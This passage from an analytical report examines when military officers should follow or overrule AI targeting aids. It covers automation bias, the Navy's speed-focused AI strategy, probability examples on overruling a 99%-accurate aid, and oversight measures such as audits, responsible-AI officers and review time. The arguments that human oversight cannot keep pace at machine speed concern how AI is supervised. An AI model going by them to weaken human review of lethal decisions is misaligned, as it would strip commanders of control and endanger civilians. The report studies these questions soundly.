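Challenging advice can also make decisions worse. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office offered an alternative to the CIA's reading of the intelligence. Douglas Feith, the official responsible for the office, said that criticising the CIA was healthy. Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the policy the administration wanted. A commander eager to attack could likewise cite automation bias to dismiss an AI's advice to wait.

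Fear of blame probably discourages officers from overriding the system. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the system, the procedure and the colleagues who agreed, but rejecting a correct one is a personal choice whose consequences may be obvious to everyone.

### The case for moving fast

Delay can also get people killed, because a crew with a missile a minute away has no time to call an expert. In the US Navy's 2026 AI strategy, Acting Secretary Hung Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026).

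The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. According to The Decoder, this is part of a "Wartime Approach", in which the department handles risk assessments and organisational obstacles as if the country were already at war. An AI War Council will approve some wartime changes to data sharing and AI deployment in advance. The Navy also wants to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to Ocean News' *Navy Approves AI & Data Strategy to Strengthen Maritime Superiority*.

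This ranking is about how fast the Navy adopts AI, not how long an officer should spend on a target. Someone can want the Navy to buy software quickly and also want officers to have ten minutes to check a building, but in practice the two goals may be hard to separate. The strategy's key metric is the average time between capturing new data and acting on it or adapting to it. A check that finds nothing wrong still adds to that time, so it makes a staff judged on the metric look worse unless the Navy also counts wrong actions.

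Others argue that human decisions are the obstacle. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the whole cycle runs at human speed if a person makes the decision, while America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, agrees that the present form of oversight cannot survive at that pace. It concludes that allied governments should redesign oversight and agree now on which judgements must remain human.

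Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the target. Suppose software identifies a vehicle on a road as a launcher, and a ten-minute check would show for certain whether it is a bus instead. Striking the bus would kill 20 people. A launcher would have a 20% chance of firing during those ten minutes and killing ten people, so waiting would lead to two deaths on average if the vehicle is a launcher. With these invented figures, checking saves lives overall if the chance that the vehicle is a bus is more than one in 11, or about 9%.

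If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, waiting usually does much less harm, so a check is worthwhile even when a mistake is very unlikely. The school in Minab was such a building. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for missile defence than for a list of fixed targets.

The law of war also requires attackers to take precautions, regardless of the average number of deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

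### When the aid is right 99% of the time

Some aids may be so accurate that officers should rarely overrule them. Suppose an officer identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, an aid identifies 99% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the aid alone will be right about 228 times and the officer alone about eight times. By the earlier formula, the aid is wrong in about 3% of their disagreements.

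An officer who overruled the aid in every disagreement would get 770 aircraft right instead of 990. Overruling it in a random tenth of those disagreements would still add about 23 mistakes and correct fewer than one.

Even when a second source agrees with the officer, the aid may still be more likely to be right. Suppose that hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common. The aid labels an aircraft hostile, the officer thinks it is friendly, and an independent source that is right 95% of the time agrees with the officer. The aid is still right about 61% of the time in such cases. Because there is a 39% chance that the aircraft is friendly, the commander may have good reason to hold fire, but should not treat it as friendly.

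Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the Navy already tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier. The computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn argues that simply putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security.

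Targeting is less predictable than a catapult launch. The terrain and weather change, the enemy tries to deceive the software, and the 99% figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs. He urged policymakers to consider what happens when a system fails in a particular environment.

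Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 aircraft appear in fog, which the tests did not cover. In fog the aid is right only 60% of the time, while the officer is still right 77% of the time. An officer who always follows the aid gets about 970 aircraft right. An officer who follows it only in clear weather gets 979 right and makes almost a third fewer mistakes.

The officer also has to judge the conditions well. Relying on personal judgement instead of the aid gains 17 right answers per 100 aircraft in fog but loses 22 per 100 in clear weather, so the habit helps only if the officer is right about the conditions more than 56% of the time. Fog would probably make the officer less accurate too, so asking for another source will often be better than overruling the aid.

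Officers cannot recognise an untested condition unless they know which conditions the system was tested in. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use a decision-support system. With a short written list of tested terrain, weather and sensors, a tired officer could check the situation against it rather than rely on a feeling that something is wrong.

### Which organisational remedies have evidence behind them?

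CSET also proposes that military units designate responsible-AI officers, who would pass on new information about the systems, promote a basic understanding of AI, and report incidents to a higher authority. They would record users' mistakes as well as flaws in the software. These officers could be useful because suppliers may offer little help in person. The former official quoted by Washington Technology guessed that AI companies have one or two people on site, if any.

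CSET models this proposal on the safety officers and mishap reports that the services already have. The analogy is reasonable, but CSET supports its case with it rather than with results from units that have tried responsible-AI officers. AI incidents are also harder to notice than aircraft crashes, because a wrong recommendation may never come to light if someone follows it.

Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a system is wrong, because they don't record how many recommendations it made. Five errors would be alarming in 50 recommendations but may be excellent in 5,000. A responsible-AI officer could therefore check 100 recommendations at random each month and raise an alarm if four or more are wrong. A system that is right 99% of the time would trigger the alarm in only about 2% of months, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 90% would trigger it in about 99%. The checks depend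 on the officer being able to find out the right answers, and at ten minutes each they would take about 17 hours of staff time a month.

It is often difficult to find out whether AI contributed to a wrongful attack. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported problems with the department's work on civilian harm, including lost or reassigned staff, the end of funding for a data platform, and a senior steering committee that had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. When asked in March whether AI had played a role in the Minab strike, Central Command declined to comment while the investigation was under way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Units that use similar tools need such findings sooner than the public does, and a confidential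 incident report could provide them.

Giving officers protected time to check AI advice has better, though indirect, experimental support. Experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people defer less to an AI when they have more time or have to pause, but neither took place in a headquarters.

A commander could protect review time by requiring at least ten minutes for each fixed target. Ten reviewers could then handle 480 targets a day, and any others would have to wait. Incoming missiles would need an exemption. The commander should also record how often staff use the exemption, because people tend to label more cases urgent when that is the only way to avoid a queue.

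The case for a recorded right to dissent rests more on precedent than on measured results. *The Good Operation* shows that a defence ministry can officially invite challenges, but not that the challenges improve decisions. A staff officer might write one sentence naming the fact in doubt, which the commander would have to read before approving the strike. Requiring a specific fact would limit the number of objections. Otherwise, an officer who recorded every disagreement with the 99% accurate aid would send the commander about 235 objections per 1,000 aircraft, nearly all of them mistaken.

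The record could also reduce the fear of blame if superiors judge an override by what the officer knew at the time. In the fog example, an officer who is right to rely on personal judgement will still be wrong in 31% of disagreements with the aid. Punishing each of those errors would teach officers to follow the aid in fog. The record should also include cases where officers accepted the AI's recommendation, so that investigators can compare them with similar cases where officers overruled it.

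The evidence that officers need refresher training is stronger than the evidence that it works. The Patriot officers lost skills they once had, and the Polish endoscopists may have too, but neither case shows how often people need retraining. CSET recommends exams for operators and regular certification for units. But Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon is working to maintain its AI users' skills, and the former official suggested that the rush to deploy the models may be the reason.

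Units can always find more urgent work than a training day. For senior leaders, the Alan Turing Institute has proposed short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. Leaders would get the briefings when they are most useful, but the most confident leaders could skip them.

It would make sense to retrain a unit whenever its AI model or theatre of operations changes, because either change can make its past experience misleading. Between retrainings, a responsible-AI officer could give staff a few cases with planted errors each month, on a practice copy of the system disconnected from real operations. If the share of errors they catch falls, the unit needs a refresher.
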